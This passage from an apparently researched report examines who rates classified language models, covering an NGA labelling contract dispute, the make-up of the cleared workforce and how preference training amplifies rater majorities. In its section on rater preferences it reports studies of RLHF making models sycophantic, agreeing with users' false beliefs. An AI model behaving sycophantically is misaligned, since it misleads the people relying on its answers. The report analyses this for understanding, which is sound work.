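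NGA also objected to how Scale would decide in its audits whether a label was correct. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Scale proposed to accept a score of 20%, which two boxes of equal size reach by sharing a third of their area. The 50% threshold used for xView1, a public set of labelled satellite images, requires them to share two thirds. Scale argued that Maven's small, crowded objects made the higher threshold unrealistic, which may be right, but it gave the court no evidence.

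Enabled's price was 33% below the government's own estimate and 15% below Scale's, which implies that Scale also bid about 21% below the estimate. Competition therefore probably kept the price down even though only one company could win. Enabled charges per label and includes its software, but the price is based on orders arriving evenly through the year. If they don't, the price would change to cover overtime and the cost of shutting teams down and restarting them. An agency that needs many comparisons at once for each new language model can expect similar terms.

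Scale protested to the Government Accountability Office in December 2025. A protest normally holds up a contract, but NGA overrode the delay, citing an "urgent and compelling need" to keep labelling going and "prevent mission failure". Scale sued in January and lost in July. It had also argued that NGA should not have credited Enabled with the record of BAE Systems, a much larger defence contractor and one of Enabled's partners. The judge thought Scale might be right, but that Enabled would most likely have received a neutral rating without BAE and stayed in the competition.

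### The other suppliers

Scale continued to do defence work after losing Sequoia. *From Prototype to Production* (Harris, 2025) announced a five-year agreement worth up to $100 million with the Pentagon's AI office in the same month that NGA chose Enabled. The agreement makes Scale's tools available on networks up to TS/SCI, where government staff can fine-tune and test language models on their own classified data. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had raised the amount to $500 million by May 2026. The agreement is closer to preference work than Sequoia is, but neither source identifies who would compare the outputs. If government staff compare them using Scale's software, the scarce people come from the agency.

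Meta, which makes language models including the one behind Defense Llama, bought a large stake in Scale in 2025. A rival developer might hesitate to show Scale's staff its unreleased models, and an agency choosing between Meta's model and a competitor's would have reason to ask whether Scale had written the test. There is no public evidence that the stake has affected any of Scale's government ratings.

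Figure Eight Federal has a lower profile, but its recruiting shows how a supplier turns cleared people into annotators. Its advertisement *Training Manager / Computer Vision Annotation (Secret)* describes a manager who designs courses for people labelling optical and radar images, helps refine their guidelines and decides how to measure their proficiency. Someone seems to have posted it carelessly, because it includes an internal comment that one duty is probably out of scope, and another duty is to follow President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The posting is undated and may predate the revocation, but outdated guidance could easily reach every annotator the manager trains.

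AI laboratories can also use their own cleared employees, such as those OpenAI has mentioned. These employees know the model well and can fix problems soon after finding them. They are less suitable as the only testers because their employer wants the model to pass. They are also more likely to be engineers than experts on subjects such as a foreign navy, so a laboratory may still need the agency's analysts for the hardest judgments.

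### One supplier, many models

The work under Sequoia extends beyond NGA to Defense Department and intelligence programmes, according to GovConWire's *NGA Selects Enabled Intelligence to Provide AI/ML Data Labeling Service*. One company's training courses and quality rules may therefore affect many models. If Scale had won with its original terms, labels that passed its audits might have failed under another supplier's rules, and agencies might not have noticed if all their data came from Scale.

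Recruitment could have a similar effect. If a supplier hires mostly through one training programme, its staff may share habits that nobody wrote into the guidelines. This probably matters less for aircraft than for language, where more depends on the rater's taste. Adding more raters who share a mistake doesn't remove it. The section on rater preferences covers this problem.

There is still a good case for a single supplier. If two companies label the same type of aircraft differently, a model trained on both datasets learns inconsistent labels. A single company can apply one set of definitions, and the agency knows who is responsible when the labels are wrong. Under Sequoia, the government also sets the labeling standards, so Enabled doesn't decide alone what counts as an aircraft. The arrangement need not be permanent either, since Scale lost the work after four years.

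Changing supplier has drawbacks, however. NGA considered whether the data rights on offer would let it pass technical data to other contractors, and rated Enabled's terms low risk. But Enabled's labelling software is free to NGA only while Enabled holds the contract. A new supplier would bring its own tools, have to train people on them, and need enough cleared staff to take over.

An agency could keep one main supplier and pay a second to repeat a sample of the work without seeing the first supplier's answers. In the starting example, repeating 5% of the comparisons would cost about $66,000. But the second supplier would need its own experts with access to the same compartment, and with only 28 suitable people in the illustrative pool, it might have to hire them from the first.

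## Who holds a clearance

Officials turn down few applicants, so the make-up of the cleared population depends mostly on who applies. Foreign citizens usually can't apply, people without a sponsor can't either, and many others don't want to. The rules on who can apply are public, but there is little research on how these rules and people's own choices affect who ends up cleared, and apparently none on cleared raters.

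### Filters that work before vetting starts

The United States generally grants clearances only to its own citizens. An agency can give a non-citizen with rare expertise a limited authorisation, but it goes no higher than Secret and would not cover the phone call in the naval example. The rule excludes permanent residents, including some of the people best able to judge what a foreign harbour official meant by a piece of slang. There seems to be no count of how many such people it excludes.

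People also can't apply for a clearance themselves, because an agency or a cleared company has to sponsor them for a particular job. A hiring manager with a deadline will prefer someone with an active clearance to an equally good candidate who would need eight months to get one. This favours people already in cleared work over academics, the self-employed and anyone changing career. That conclusion follows from the incentives, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

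Military recruits avoid the problem because the armed forces sponsor them. *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in DON’s Personnel Security* (Lo, Ciani and colleagues, 2023) covers 976,858 people in the security programme of the Department of the Navy (DON) between 2017 and 2019. About 56% were active-duty or reserve members of the Navy and Marine Corps, about a quarter were civil servants, and 18% were contractors. The military share is naturally high in a Navy dataset, and this one doesn't show how many of the civilians had served earlier. Military service is clearly a major way into cleared work, but there appears to be no public figure for the share of all cleared people who came through it.

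The military recruits disproportionately from the South, rural areas and places with large bases, according to earlier research summarised in *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* (Bryant, Swaney and Urben, 2021). The Northeast is underrepresented, and many recruits come from families with a history of service. This evidence is fairly strong for recruits in general, but it does not distinguish those who get a clearance.

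Location further narrows the pool, because raters must live near an accredited site. The annotator jobs described earlier were in Falls Church, just outside Washington, and in St Louis. The Washington suburbs are neither rural nor typical of the South, so the two regional biases may partly cancel out in a pool that mixes veterans with local hires. This is a guess based on a handful of job advertisements.

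The last filter is personal preference, since some people want to work on national security and others would refuse. *Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976-1997* (2000) describes military personnel as above average in patriotism, nationalism and conservatism, and considers whether they held those attitudes before enlisting or acquired them in service. A pool of veterans would have the attitudes either way, but if people acquire them in service, a civilian annotator who never served may not share them. The surveys are nearly 30 years old, and there seems to be no equivalent for civilians who choose intelligence work.

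### What vetting adds

Officials judge applicants against 13 published guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which cover foreign ties, debts, drug use, criminal conduct and other possible signs of unreliability. A foreign relative or an unpaid bill does not automatically disqualify anyone, because officials weigh the whole record. Still, the guidelines create more work for some groups than for others. An immigrant with parents abroad has more to explain than someone whose family has always lived in the United States, and may also speak a language the agency needs.

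A RAND study, *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues, 2022), examined possible barriers for Black Americans but could not measure bias. The clearance process does not record race. The separate hiring process does, but combining the two sets of records was beyond the study's scope. The study instead lists possible causes of bias. Some are social, such as differences in wealth and in contact with the criminal justice system. Others involve the judgment of investigators and adjudicators, who may favour people like themselves, look for evidence that confirms a first impression, or judge a person by the average of a group.

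A follow-up, RAND's *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce*, found potential for bias in the wording of the forms and guidelines. It also found that vetting staff learn about cognitive bias but get no training modules on working with applicants from diverse backgrounds. According to ClearanceJobs' *Report Asks Questions About Bias in the Clearance Process* (2023), RAND singled out the questions on criminal conduct and finances because minority applicants are more likely to have something to report in both areas. These are good reasons to suspect bias, but neither study shows how many people it has kept out.

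Lo and colleagues, working for the Pentagon's personnel security research centre, did have the records to test this, and said they knew of no earlier study of its kind. They matched personnel files to security files by social security number and compared outcomes across groups. Of the people whose cases officials decided during the three years, 1.3% of Black personnel and 1.4% of White personnel received a statement of reasons, the formal notice that the government intends to deny or revoke a clearance. Final refusals and revocations came to 0.5% in both groups. Outcomes were also the same for women and men, and for service members born abroad and those born in the United States. The one exception was that American Indian and Alaskan Native women were more likely than White women to have some negative outcome.

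The study's tables are also the best available data on who is in access, at least in the Navy department. The shares below are calculated from the study's counts and exclude people whose sex or race was unknown.

| Group | Everyone in the programme | People in access |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| White | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Black | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Hispanic (any race) | 11.5% | 11.5% |
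| Asian or Pacific Islander | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Multiracial | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The two columns are almost identical. Between 70% and 71% of every racial group was in access, which is strange because these groups presumably differ in rank, age and type of job. The study also found almost no differences between sailors and contractors, or between young and old. Lo and colleagues cite earlier findings that Black and Hispanic sailors and Marines were more likely than White ones to face an investigation or court martial, but security incident reports were about equally common among those in access, at 2.6% for both Black and White personnel and 2.5% for Hispanic personnel.

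The authors suggest that vetting treats everyone alike because it is standardised, mostly blind to race and subject to legal review. That could explain equal refusal rates, but it less easily explains why sailors and contractors have equal rates of security incidents. A matching fault that attached many security records to the wrong people would produce similar tables. There is no direct evidence of such a fault, but until someone repeats the analysis on other data, the results only weakly support the claim that vetting is neutral.

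Even if the result is right, it covers only people who were already in the programme, not those who saw the form and gave up or took another job while waiting. Government Executive's *Is the Security Clearance Process Keeping Diverse Candidates from Fed Jobs?* (2022) reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, was reviewing delays among the slowest 10% of applicants. Lo and colleagues recommended studying whether some groups wait longer, but there seem to be no public figures on this.

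### Intelligence staff, the armed forces and annotators

The intelligence agencies employ a higher proportion of women than the Navy department does. Women made up 38.8% of their workforce in 2018 (ClearanceJobs, 2019). That share is unlikely to have changed much by fiscal 2023, since ODNI's report for that year found hiring and retention trends largely unchanged. ClearanceJobs also reported that women, minorities and people with disabilities all still had a smaller share of intelligence jobs than of federal jobs or of the civilian workforce.

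ODNI's *Annual Demographic Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) is the latest known edition, and it is unclear whether ODNI has stopped publishing the report. The U.S. Code's *Annual report on hiring and retention of minority employees* requires the Director to send the figures to Congress every year. ODNI has published them since 2016 for transparency, so it could presumably stop without breaking the law. For the armed forces, Lo and colleagues cite a seven-year-old Pentagon report (2019), which found that the enlisted ranks were racially diverse, the officer corps less so, and women underrepresented.

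None of these figures is specific to cleared annotators, and there appears to be no public breakdown of that group by sex, race, age, region or previous career. The general figures are a poor substitute because one employer's staff can differ greatly from the wider cleared population, as Enabled Intelligence's mostly neurodivergent workforce does. The senior analysts who would compare intelligence summaries are probably another distinct group, older and with more years in government. The Navy figures are least reliable for contractors, the people a commercial supplier would use, because their race was more often missing from the records.

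### Whether insiders are more hawkish

Research on veterans and officers partly supports and partly contradicts the common worry that a pool of insiders will be hawkish, meaning quicker than other people to favour military force.

*Speak softly and carry a big stick?* (Gelpi and Feaver, 2002) compared the share of veterans in the US executive branch and Congress with the country's record in militarised disputes from 1816 to 1992. When the share was higher, the United States was less likely to start a dispute but used more force in those it did start. If raters think the same way, they might mark down an answer that recommends a first strike but prefer the heavier option when a war is already under way. An agency that gave its raters a single hawkishness score could miss both tendencies, because they would cancel out.

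The finding is a correlation across nearly two centuries of data on governments, not individuals. The share of veterans in office tends to rise after major wars, when a country may have other reasons to avoid a new one. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* raises another possibility, that officers are cautious because civilian leaders can punish them for a botched operation, not because they have seen combat. A rater who chooses the more aggressive of two answers risks no such punishment, so caution that depends on oversight might not carry over to rating. Cross-country findings on how civilian control affects the use of force are mixed, according to *Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force* (2026).

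In a more recent test that looked at individuals, Kenwick, a political scientist at Rutgers University, analysed 36,456 speeches in Congress that referred to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2001 and 2014. Veterans were no more hawkish or dovish in overall tone than other members. But members who had not served spoke more negatively about the wars when the casualties included people from their own districts or states, and veterans did not. Kenwick argues that veterans are slower to change their minds because they know more about military affairs and have the social standing of experts. A rater who was slow to change their mind would give consistent judgments, which is helpful if the judgments are good. Politicians also have parties and voters to please, so their speeches are an imperfect guide to what they would choose in private.

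Members of Congress are also unusual, so for rating it is more useful to compare military personnel with the general public, from which commercial developers can recruit almost anyone. *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?* (Zwald and Berejikian, 2022) reports a survey of 470 active-duty officers and a representative sample of Americans about the use of force, involvement abroad and the causes and costs of future wars. The results confirmed parts of the traditional picture of a conservative military in a liberal society, but the two groups also differed in important ways that don't fit it, so it would be too simple to describe officers as more hawkish than the public.

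All this research covers officers, veterans or politicians. A civilian satellite analyst who has never served may not resemble any of them, and there seems to be no comparable survey of intelligence staff.

### How much variety a small pool keeps

The best argument against worrying about a narrow pool of raters is that cleared people vary widely in their jobs and opinions. The roughly 2.3 million people with access to classified information include linguists, mechanics, lawyers and engineers.

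Bryant and colleagues surveyed 1,218 officers and West Point cadets between 2017 and 2020. About a quarter agreed that military culture is generally superior to the rest of society. The share was 31% among Republicans, compared with 15% among Democrats; it was 27% among White respondents, compared with 14% among Black respondents. About 30% of cadets thought that people who haven't served generally shouldn't question or criticise the military, compared with 11% of mid-career and senior officers. The sample was mostly from the Army, had fewer than 100 Black respondents and was not meant to represent the whole officer corps. It also left out enlisted personnel, who may be closer to the typical entry-level annotator.

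Attitudes like these could affect ratings even on questions unrelated to going to war. *Twice the Citizen* argues that military personnel who believe in their own superiority have less confidence in civilian leaders and favour limiting those leaders' authority. A rater who holds that view might mark down a summary for criticising a commander or for deferring to a civilian official.

Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed future officers in 12 Army training battalions about cases where protecting civilians conflicts with gaining a military advantage or keeping troops safe. Democratic-leaning cadets generally gave civilians more priority than Republican-leaning cadets did, and part of the gap remained after sustained military training. Two fully trained officers could therefore disagree about a model's answer that recommends calling off a strike because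 homes are nearby.

But a rating project draws on only a small part of the cleared population. In the illustrative naval example, it uses 28 people who share a compartment and a speciality and may well share an office. If an agency picked them at random from a population with the Navy's share of women, it would expect about seven women but could easily get anywhere from three to 11. If three of the raters, again picked at random, judged each pair of summaries, about 44% of the pairs would have no female rater. The same arithmetic applies to any minority of similar size, such as people with a particular political outlook. Actual teams are rarely random, and an agency that hires through personal contacts could easily end up with a more lopsided one.

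The cleared population is therefore varied, but the raters on any one project may not be. This is less of a concern for tasks that need only a Secret clearance, because the agency can choose from thousands of people and deliberately mix services, ranks and specialisms. In a small compartment, the agency would have to check who its raters are. It could ask them about their service, rank, specialism and home region, store the answers with each judgment, and see whether the groups disagree. With only 28 people, a few such details could identify a rater, so the categories would have to be broad.

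## How rater preferences become model behaviour

If the 28 naval specialists in the earlier example lean one way, a model trained on their comparisons will often lean further the same way. This follows from the standard formulas of preference training, which are short enough to work through by hand.

### From choices to scores

Call the cautious summary in the naval example X and the blunt one, which says the squadron will sail on Thursday, Y. The reward model gives each a score, r(X) and r(Y). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula published in 1952, connects the scores to raters' choices:

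P(X beats Y) = exp(r(X)) ÷ [exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y))]

P is the probability that a rater picks X, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if X scores one point higher and 88% if X scores two points higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to both leaves it unchanged.

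To train the reward model, software adjusts the scores until the choices that raters actually made look as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a penalty called the loss, which for one comparison is:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d))

The winner is the answer the rater chose, log is the natural logarithm, and σ converts a score gap d into the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the winner is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 when the winner is two points behind.

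Suppose 76 of 100 raters pick X. Widening the gap d in X's favour lowers the loss on 76 comparisons and raises it on 24. The average loss is lowest when σ(d) equals 0.76, which means a gap of 1.15 points. Training pushes a reward model towards this gap, but a real model has to fit thousands of different pairs at once and will not match each one exactly.

The loss does not record why 24 people disagreed. They may have misread the reports, preferred a shorter text, or known something about the harbour official that the others didn't. The formula treats all raters as sharing one underlying preference and differing only by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that ignoring real differences can bias the scores.

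### From scores to behaviour

In the next stage, developers train the main model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from where it started, usually the version that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The quantity to maximise is:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π stands for the trained model's probabilities of giving each answer, and π₀ for the starting model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. It is the average of log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) over the answers y that the trained model gives, and it is zero if the two models are identical. β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers include a penalty because the reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those the raters saw.

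The best possible model under this rule has a simple form:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and a smaller β makes that factor grow faster. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to derive the method that skips the reward model. That method has the same target, so the raters still influence the result.

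When only two answers are compared, Z cancels out and the two stages combine into one line:

final odds of X = starting odds of X × (raters' odds of X) to the power 1/β

Odds are the probability of X divided by the probability of Y. When β is 0.5, the power is 2, so raters' odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1.

### Two groups and three pools

In an example with invented figures, analysts trained to flag uncertainty (group A) prefer the cautious summary X 90% of the time, and people who brief commanders (group B) prefer it 20% of the time. If the pool has equal numbers from each group, a randomly chosen rater picks X with probability 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55. The table shows what happens if the starting model is equally likely to write X or the alternative summary.

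| Pool | Raters choosing X | Reward gap | Model gives X, β = 1 | Model gives X, β = 0.5 | Model gives X, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 80% A, 20% B | 76% | 1.15 | 76% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| All A | 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

For the middle row at β = 0.5, the raters' odds are 0.76 ÷ 0.24, or 3.17. Squaring them gives odds of about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

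Raising group A's share of the pool from 50% to 80% increases the raters' preference for X by 21 percentage points, but it increases the model's use of X by 31. An officer from group B who would choose the blunt summary four times out of five then gets it about once in eleven times. If β is 0.1, even the balanced pool produces a model that nearly always hedges, although its raters were almost evenly divided.

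### Why training exaggerates the majority

The exaggeration comes from maximising reward. If one answer scores even slightly higher than the others, the best policy without a penalty is to give it every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a 51% to 49% preference split, which unpenalised training turns into 100% to 0%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the reward objective, and describes the penalty as only counteracting it.

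When β is 1 and the starting model is even, the two forces balance exactly and the model reproduces the raters' split. Developers have a reason to set β lower. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that weakening the penalty generally improved two models' performance on a chat benchmark, until it became too weak. At low settings, the training target concentrates on few answers, according to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, so more careful training would not bring back the minority's answer. The values of β in the table are only a guide to real projects, because rescaling the rewards changes what a given β means.

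The result also depends on the starting model. If that model writes the cautious summary only 20% of the time, then at β = 0.5 the 80/20 pool raises the share to 71%, while the balanced pool raises it to 27%. With the balanced pool, the model still usually writes the blunt summary, even though most of its raters preferred the cautious one. It is unusual for a starting model to be equally likely to write either answer. When Xiao and colleagues generated random pairs of answers from two small models, the starting model often overwhelmingly favoured one of the pair. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra word makes a particular answer less probable.

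Xiao and colleagues proposed a different penalty, designed to reproduce the reward model's split, which cut the mismatch by 29% on one model and 41% on the other. If the rater pool were lopsided, such a method would reproduce that imbalance.

Developers should not necessarily want a model to reproduce the split among raters. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to repeat it in half of its answers. If the cautious summary is right and a quarter of the raters overlooked the weak source, a model that gives that summary 91% of the time is better than one that gives it 76% of the time. But if the raters serve different readers, exaggerating the majority preference deprives some readers of the summary they need. Both kinds of disagreement are common in intelligence work, and they look the same in the comparison data.

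The best experimental support concerns sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved for an idealised version of training that if raters favour agreement, the reward model learns to favour it too, and further training makes the model agree more. They then took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on about 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of replies on those prompts and fell on the others. Which kind of reply scored higher therefore predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall, although the size of the change in a commercial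 model would depend on details that the proof leaves out.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, without testing it, that the problem is worse when the prompt's writer rates the answers, because a rater who shares the prompt's mistaken assumption will prefer the answer that repeats it. This deserves attention in a small compartment, where the analyst who asks about a naval base may be one of the few people allowed to judge the reply.

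### Random error and shared bias

A tired rater may click the wrong button. These mistakes go in both directions, so they mostly cancel out over many labels. They don't change which answer is ahead, but they do pull the result towards an even split. If raters make this mistake on one comparison in ten, a true preference of 76% shows up as 71%.

Collecting more labels does not reduce a bias that all the raters share. Suppose an agency wants a model for staff who are half group A and half group B, so the correct rate for X is 55%, but every available rater belongs to group A. With 100 independent labels, the measured rate will typically fall within about three points of 90%. With 10,000, it will typically fall within about 0.3 points of 90%, so the agency will be more certain of a rate that is still 35 points too high.

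Raters can share a bias without belonging to a different group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distressing material could shift what a whole workforce rewards. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of labels come from affected raters, and each of those labels is 15 points more likely to favour a certain style. The pool's overall rate then moves by three points (0.20 × 0.15), however many labels are collected. After training, a shift from 50% to 53% would become 56% at β = 0.5 and 77% at β = 0.1.

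This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the size of the effect in real systems has not yet been measured. But the arithmetic applies to any common cause, which for cleared raters could be a shared office, guide or training course. A supplier that checks quality by measuring how often its raters agree would not notice a shared bias, because it raises agreement.

### How much another label from the same rater is worth

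Even without bias, 10,000 labels from 20 people tell a developer less about raters in general than 10,000 labels from 1,000 people. Each person has habits, and after a few hundred comparisons further labels mostly repeat them. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The total number of labels is n, the number from each rater is m, and ρ (rho) is the within-rater correlation. It is zero if two labels from one person are no more alike than two labels from different people, and one if a person's labels are all the same. The result is the number of independent labels that would give the same precision.

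If ρ is 0.05, 10,000 labels from 20 raters (500 each) are equivalent to 10,000 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.05), or about 385 independent labels. The same number of labels from 1,000 raters (ten each) is equivalent to 10,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.05), or about 6,900. The last column of the next table applies the formula to the 28 naval specialists, who would give 30,000 labels if three of them judged each of 10,000 pairs.

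| Within-rater correlation ρ | 20 raters, 500 labels each | 1,000 raters, 10 labels each | 28 raters, 30,000 labels in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,669 | 9,174 | 2,563 |
| 0.05 | 385 | 6,897 | 550 |
| 0.10 | 196 | 5,263 | 278 |
| 0.20 | 99 | 3,571 | 139 |

The values of ρ are guesses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who rate language models.

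A rater's labels are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, however many the rater gives. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this ceiling to repeated ratings by a language model, and the algebra is the same for a person. At ρ = 0.05 the ceiling is 20. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of labels needed to match a given number of independent ones. At the same ρ, returns diminish quickly, since one rater needs 19 labels to match ten independent ones and 361 to match 19.

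An agency buying cleared ratings would gain more information by adding raters than by collecting more labels from each one. If the 20 raters gave 1,000 labels each instead of 500, the effective sample would rise only from 385 to about 393, and the extra 10,000 labels would cost roughly $260,000 at the $26 per comparison estimated earlier. Spreading the original 10,000 labels over 40 people would almost double the effective sample, to about 743, at no extra cost per label, but the agency would have difficulty finding another 20 cleared raters.

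The formula describes averages, such as how strongly raters as a whole prefer caution. It underestimates how useful labels are when everyone agrees. If the model needs to learn that miscounting the ships is bad, 500 labels from one careful analyst on 500 different reports may be nearly as useful as labels from 500 analysts, because another analyst would have given the same answers.

In another respect it is too optimistic, because it assumes that raters are independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to groups of colleagues, with m as the number of people in a group. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, and each gives one label, they are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. By the same calculation, 28 specialists in one office would be equivalent to fewer than eight.

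A large effective sample does not prevent bias. A thousand raters, all from group A, provide the equivalent of thousands of independent labels, but the model will still learn group A's preference.

### What pooling hides

Reward models usually receive the prompt and the answers but not the rater's identity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be the rater's career, the version of the guide or the day of the week. The paper proves that when developers pool data with hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

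The rule can pass over an answer that would beat every other one head to head. Suppose there is a third summary, Z, which lists the reports without giving a judgment. Sixty percent of raters rank the summaries X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

| Summary | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
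| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Summary X would beat either rival in a head-to-head vote, but Y has the highest average and gets the highest reward. This may be a sensible compromise, since Y is nobody's last choice. But if the developer had never generated Z, X would have won. The ranking therefore depends partly on which answers the developer shows raters.

Comparisons also don't record how much each choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Those users mildly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, and training on their choices removes information that a poorer minority badly needs. In the naval example, four raters might slightly prefer a summary without a caveat, while the fifth strongly prefers one with it, knowing that the source has lied before. The standard loss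 counts only the choices, so training would favour the summary without the caveat by four to one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit to raters from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when the hidden differences are ordinary noise that follows the same pattern for every answer. Giving extreme preferences less weight can also be desirable, because a small group with very strong opinions could otherwise dominate.

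Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like X best pretended to prefer Z over Y, Y's average would drop to 40% and X would win. There is no evidence that any rater of a government model has done this. But if 28 raters label equal amounts, each supplies 3.6% of the labels, compared with 0.1% in a pool of 1,000, so one person with a strong view about how intelligence should be written has more to gain from misreporting.

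The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores. Later work has qualified it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that training does respect head-to-head majorities if only one person labels each pair, and a proof that, as the pool grows, majority preferences almost certainly contain a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. No set of scores can represent such a cycle. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endless answers and changes during training. The Borda count is therefore best treated as a description of how pooling tends to work, not an exact account of any one model.

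Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed the effect of hidden differences on real data. In a public Anthropic dataset, some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the more harmless one. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the harmless one on 3.7% of these prompts. One trained on both sets of labels, with nothing to mark which was which, did so on 25.1%. An agency that merges comparisons made under two versions of its rating guide could create a similar conflict without noticing.

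Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting the raters' choices. In one version of this model, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the combined set. The method could suit a small compartment because it does not require recording who the raters are. But it detects disagreement among raters, so it would miss a bias they all share.

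Finding out which kinds of rater disagree is harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that unrecorded rater types can't be identified from comparisons of two answers, and that rankings of three or more are needed. An agency that keeps only anonymous comparisons of two answers may therefore be unable to tell its analysts' choices from its briefers' later, or to give one group more weight.

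### Where the simple model fails

The formulas assume that human choices supply the reward, but in much of current training they don't. Developers can instead write rules for what a good answer looks like and have a model judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs) apply them. Shapira and colleagues see their results as an argument for this kind of supervision, because it could avoid raters' biases. The formulas for turning scores into behaviour still apply, but the preferences come from whoever wrote the rules and from the model judge. If one cleared analyst writes the rule about hedging, the relevant sample is one person, however many comparisons the judge makes.

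Preference data can also be small next to everything else a model learns from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a recipe from the open model Olmo 3, with 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. Both come after pretraining on a far larger body of text. The starting odds in the formula reflect this earlier learning. If the starting model gives the cautious summary only 1% of the time, the 80/20 pool raises that to just 9% at β = 0.5. If the starting model never gives it, no reward can change that, because the formula multiplies starting odds of zero.

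Even a small preference stage can change a model's behaviour considerably. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a version of Olmo 3 trained on 260,000 pairs and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at that stage. The data included 125,000 pairs chosen by a simple rule and 125,000 chosen with a model judge. Training only on the rule-based pairs produced a larger increase than training only on the judged ones. Some habits that people blame on human raters can therefore appear with hardly any human rating. Adding more pairs does not always help either, since *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that performance peaked at different amounts of preference data for different tasks.

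The formulas are also less useful for mathematics, programming and other work that software can check, because an unbalanced pool of raters doesn't directly affect the reward there. If the checked reward still favours bad answers, Shapira and colleagues attribute the problem to how the check was specified. But training on checkable tasks doesn't necessarily undo what raters or judges taught the model earlier. In Olmo 3, the increase in sycophantic agreement persisted through a later stage of such training.

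Parts of the naval task can be checked. Software can test whether a summary gives the right number of ships, and within a week it will be clear whether the squadron sailed on Thursday. Over hundreds of forecasts, an agency could check whether events described as "likely" happened about as often as that word implies. But a single outcome can't show how much doubt a summary should have expressed, so raters still have to judge that.

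## What happens when different groups rate or write the tests

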